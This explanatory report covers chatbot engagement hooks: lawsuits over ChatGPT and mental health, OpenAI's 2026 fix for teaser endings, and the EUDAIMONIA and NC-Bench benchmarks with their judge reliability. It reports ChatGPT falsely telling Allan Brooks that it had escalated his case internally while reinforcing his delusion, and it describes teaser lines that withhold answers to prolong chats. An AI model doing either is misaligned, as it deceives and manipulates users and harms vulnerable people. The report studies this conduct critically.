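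The case is now part of a larger proceeding. A San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on mental health to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August 2026, another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That approval was an organisational step, and the claim about the note remains an allegation.

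The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also lists a suit by Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. In May 2025, just after the GPT-4o rollback, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over some 300 hours. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and broke free of the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

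The evidence for this case is firmer than for most because an outsider, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, obtained the full transcripts with Brooks's permission and read them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks realised the truth and wanted to alert OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks doubted this, it claimed to have raised an alarm manually. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

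ChatGPT could not keep these promises, just as it could not deliver the Spotify playlist it offered Lila Shroff, but here the stakes were far higher. The false promises also gave Brooks a reason to come back. A few hours later he asked for the "status" of the report, and ChatGPT told him that staff would review the conversation as a serious incident. Nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone designed the promises to bring him back, but they could have had that effect on someone who was trying to get away.

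OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. Adler wants companies to go further and nudge users to end long chats and start new ones, partly because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

### When ending the conversation could do harm

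A chatbot that stopped talking would probably have been a relief to someone in Brooks's position, but its silence could feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed thoughts of suicide.

Whether a sentence is a hook therefore depends on the conversation. "Do you want to tell me more about that?" is padding after a question about boilers, but may be the right thing to ask a person who has said they don't want to be alive. Moore and colleagues say that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, as long as the listener handles it sensitively.

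In Moore and colleagues' data, chatbots did not respond reliably to users in distress. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged their pain in about 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. It appeared to encourage or assist self-harm in about 10%, but that figure is uncertain because human reviewers agreed with only three of the ten such findings they checked. Moore and colleagues also doubt that giving out a helpline number is enough, since many of their participants went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot. They suggest exploring whether trained crisis responders could join the chat, so that the conversation could continue with a person involved.

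## ChatGPT's teasers in 2026, OpenAI's correction and how newer models compare

OpenAI's next correction followed complaints about much more ordinary conversations. On 7 March 2026, users on Reddit began comparing the teasers ChatGPT had given them. One had asked about wolf cuts, a type of shaggy haircut. ChatGPT ended its answer by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts", which it said could ruin the result, especially for that user's hair type, but it didn't name the mistake. Other users reported offers of a life-changing three-minute hack and a foolproof method known to fashion photographers, according to MediaCat UK.

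Some users said the promised information didn't exist or that ChatGPT never gave it to them, but nobody counted how often this happened. Within two days, people had posted several guides to stopping ChatGPT's teasers. The news aggregator Particle.news mentions users who said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

OpenAI didn't reply to MediaCat's questions, but on 16 March it announced an update to its model GPT-5.3 Instant with a single sentence in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The company wrote that the update "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", and gave as examples "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

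The haircut teaser contains none of those phrases, and "If you want" can introduce a useful offer, such as the formal complaint for the tenant with the broken boiler. OpenAI may have meant the phrases only as examples, but they concern the wording of a closing line, and a model could drop all three and still withhold information about the mistake that ruins a haircut.

### Which model wrote the teasers

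MediaCat linked the teasers to GPT-5.4, whereas OpenAI corrected GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI released both models just before the complaints, GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March, so the dates don't show which one produced the teasers. GPT-5.3 Instant is the more likely source of most of the teasers, because OpenAI named it in the correction and, at its launch, called it an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. MediaCat doesn't identify the model that wrote the haircut teaser. GPT-5.4 may have produced teasers too, since Particle.news cites an Android Headlines report that OpenAI was making similar adjustments to it.

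The habit was older than either model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), shows answers from the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, to the same four prompts. Three of the four answers from each model end by inviting another message. Some of these invitations are reasonable, since someone who wants the trajectory of an arrow has to supply its speed and the distance.

The baseball answers are harder to defend. The user asked for the biggest signing of the off-season and why it mattered for the sport's long-term outlook. After a very long reply, GPT-5.3 Instant offered to explain why the off-season had felt quieter than expected, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". The user had already asked about the next phase of MLB (Major League Baseball). GPT-5.2 Instant ended with a similar offer, to examine whether the signing helped competitive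 balance "or quietly undermines it". OpenAI presented the newer answer as an improvement and did not comment on its ending.

### Retention, training or tone

MediaCat's first explanation for the teasers is commercial. According to figures it cites from OpenAI's end-of-year promotion, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. The analyst Benedict Evans described this usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep". If people used ChatGPT more, it would be worth more to advertisers. Extra messages prompted by teasers can also earn money when they come from people who see adverts, unlike those from subscribers. But MediaCat has no evidence that anyone at OpenAI added the teasers for this reason.

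Its second explanation is that testers may have asked more follow-up questions after answers with hooks, and that training then reinforced the hooks. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow is consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI didn't describe the feedback or how it used it.

MediaCat also asks whether GPT-5.4 prompted people to continue because it could handle long conversations. This is less convincing, because there is no particular reason why that ability would make a model prolong conversations, and OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth".

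The teasers could also be a side effect of the change in tone. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer "dead ends", by which it mainly meant needless refusals, and to drop overbearing phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." A model that learns to avoid dead ends might also learn to end its answers by inviting a reply. This could explain why the closing lines became catchier in March, but not why ChatGPT began writing them, because GPT-5.2 Instant already did.

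The launch post is some evidence that OpenAI did not secretly add teasers to keep people talking. If it had, it would have been unlikely to advertise its new model with two examples that ended in teasers. Whoever picked the examples probably saw nothing wrong with how they ended. OpenAI could still have wanted the follow-ups and regarded them as good service.

OpenAI's correction came nine days after the Reddit discussion, which shows that the company was willing to give up at least some of whatever extra conversation the teasers produced. The teasers may still have been deliberate, since a company would also withdraw a deliberate feature that annoyed its customers. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong after the GPT-4o episode, but this time it didn't say what had caused the problem, how it had made the change or how much less common teasers had become.

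The alleged GPT-5 system prompt from August 2025 banned the phrase "if you want, I can". If that leak was genuine, OpenAI had to act against the same phrase twice in about seven months. That looks more like a habit that training keeps bringing back than one the company was trying to teach the model.

### After the correction

OpenAI didn't mention teasers again in its model notes from later that spring, up to 28 May. On 5 May it replaced ChatGPT's default model with one that, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), gave "clearer, more concise answers". On 28 May it adjusted that model to write fewer overlong replies. Shorter answers may well contain fewer offers, but OpenAI didn't claim this.

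The late September and October entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) don't mention closing lines either, but they do describe new features relevant to the same problem. Since 7 October, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still working, then add findings "without another prompt", which is the opposite of a teaser. Two days later, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding product, that suggests the user's next message in the message box. The user can accept the suggestion with one key, ignore it or turn the feature off. Like a closing offer, the suggestion makes it easier to continue, but it doesn't add to the answer or hold anything back from it.

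On 28 October OpenAI also began letting some subscribers in the United States exchange text messages with their "dot", an agent that keeps working between conversations. The dot can text first, with updates that "may be relevant". Users have to turn texting on, so they have chosen to hear from it, unlike people who get unprompted messages from a Meta character. Whether they welcome the texts will depend on what OpenAI counts as relevant.

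### How EUDAIMONIA compares models

OpenAI's announcements can't show whether newer models use fewer hooks than older ones, or how ChatGPT compares with its rivals. Those comparisons require sending the same messages to many models and judging the answers by the same rules. An earlier benchmark, DarkBench (2025), had a category called "user retention", but it relied on prompts invented for the test. *EUDAIMONIA*, first released in May 2026 and since extended to models from September, uses messages that people sent to ChatGPT, along with rewritten versions of such messages.

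The researchers began with WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations with ChatGPT. They used a series of increasingly powerful AI filters to find English small talk in which ChatGPT's first reply broke one of nine rules, which forbid things like flattery, claims of human emotion and engagement hooks. After removing near-duplicates, they had 322 opening messages. They then had AI models rewrite other messages to make violations more likely, adding 647 for a total of 969.

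Three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, answered every message. Whenever one of them broke a rule, that rule became a check for that message. This produced 3,147 checks, about 510 of them for hooks. Each of the 26 models under test then answered each message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers:

violation rate = checks on which the model broke the rule / all checks

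The table shows this rate for some of the models. The last column comes from another test, on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. In that test, a model fails a check if it breaks the rule in any of its replies.

| Model | All rules, opening messages | All rules, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
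| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

OpenAI's recent models have improved steadily on this measure. xAI's Grok improved most, with its rate falling from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7 in 19 months. But these rates combine all nine rules, so a model could improve only by flattering people less, without using fewer teasers.

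Across all the answers, the judge found hooks in about 49% of the hook checks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 36.3% of these checks, which is higher than its overall failure rate. Letting it reason at length before answering lowered its hook rate only slightly, to 34.1%. Grok-4.7 had the lowest hook rate of the 26 models, more than 50 percentage points below the highest.

The researchers selected messages that had already drawn violations from older models, so a rate of 49% doesn't mean that chatbots use hooks in half their answers. Suppose older models used a hook in 5% of their replies to small talk, and a new model used one in 36% of those same cases. If the new model used no hooks elsewhere, its rate across all small talk would be under 2%.

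The search for longer conversations gives a rough idea of how common hooks are in ordinary use. A first filter found 5,314 conversations in which ChatGPT's opening reply was clean and the small talk continued. Further filters and a manual review confirmed a hook in a later ChatGPT reply in 126 of them, or about 2%. The true share is probably higher, since the filters did much of the sorting and will have missed some. Hooks were the most common fault the researchers found in those later replies, accounting for 126 of 273 confirmed violations.

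### How reliable the hook verdicts are

An answer fails if the judge finds any one of eight kinds of hook. These include cliffhangers and guilt, but also telling users that the chatbot is always there for them, urging them to "Try it and let me know!" and adding an affectionate sign-off to a neutral answer. So a model could have a high hook rate without writing any teasers.

The verdicts also depend on how the test messages are worded. The researchers reworded two messages that tested for hooks, each in three ways that kept its meaning, and compared the verdicts for six models. The verdict changed in 14 of the 36 comparisons (38.9%), the highest share for any of the nine rules, which averaged 21.9%. Two messages are a very small sample, and chatbots vary their answers anyway, so some verdicts would probably have changed with identical wording. Across all nine rules, rewording added violations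 about as often as it removed them. These errors may therefore largely cancel out over hundreds of checks, though a single verdict is still unreliable.

The choice of judge matters even more. In another test, pairs of people assessed 20 answers for hooks, using the judge's rubric, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of three AI judges. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two judges who guessed at random would still agree about half the time. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa:

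κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Who assessed the answers for hooks | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 95% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | 82.5% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | 77.5% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 and a person | 57.5% | 0.18 |

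Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 48% for GPT-5.4, so the model did only slightly better than guessing. It was also much stricter. When it reassessed the answers from the main test, it found hooks in 79.3% of the hook checks, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49.3%. A published hook rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which model judged the answers.

The 95% agreement between people suggests that they can recognise a hook fairly consistently once they have a definition, although the annotators belonged to the research group and judged only 20 answers. AI judges have more trouble applying the same rubric. The researchers had refined it until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of it, which may partly explain why that model did best.

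The three judges did rank the models in nearly the same order on all nine rules together, which makes the overall ranking more credible. But judges can agree on a ranking and still disagree about what an experiment found. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges scored how far chatbots encouraged users' emotional attachment. Their scores were strongly correlated, but they reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 comparisons planned in advance.

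EUDAIMONIA also can't show whether OpenAI's March correction worked. GPT-5.3 Instant wasn't among the 26 models, and the researchers sent every message without a system prompt, so the tests left out ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which may well affect its closing lines. The filters were designed to discard requests for information, so they would probably have excluded the question about wolf cuts. To test the correction, researchers could ask ChatGPT itself practical questions before and after an update, and count the closing lines that withhold something the user needed.

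### Failing to stop

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation because it doesn't recognise that the user has finished. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests this with short, scripted conversations. In some, the user closes the topic with a phrase such as "Got it" or "Thanks", and in others the user abandons it with "Never mind". A model writes the next line, and an AI judge classifies what that line does. In the paper's example of a failure, a user asks about an idea of Wittgenstein's, gets a good answer and says "Got it", and the chatbot explains the idea again.

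Across seven models, replies were acceptable 75% of the time when the user closed the topic and 84% of the time when the user dropped it. Most failures were cases where the model went on answering, which accounted for 81% of failures after a closing phrase and 57% after "Never mind". The models differed widely. In the set of everyday conversations, Alibaba's small Qwen model responded properly to every closing phrase, while the smallest of Meta's Llama models did so for 55%.

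The same models also had trouble with requests unrelated to ending a conversation. When a user asked them to repeat something, they usually rephrased it, and when a document didn't contain the answer to a question, they often answered anyway. The researchers suggest that the Llama models had learned to be so helpful that they suppressed simple acknowledgements. This is a more natural explanation than a plan to keep users talking, especially since a second explanation of Wittgenstein is unlikely to make anyone stay.

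Six of the seven models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, rarely kept talking when a user wanted to stop. The results may therefore be weak evidence about the large models behind ChatGPT. They also explain long-windedness better than they explain teasers. The haircut teaser withheld the one thing the user would have wanted to know, which is a different problem from giving an unneeded answer after "Got it".
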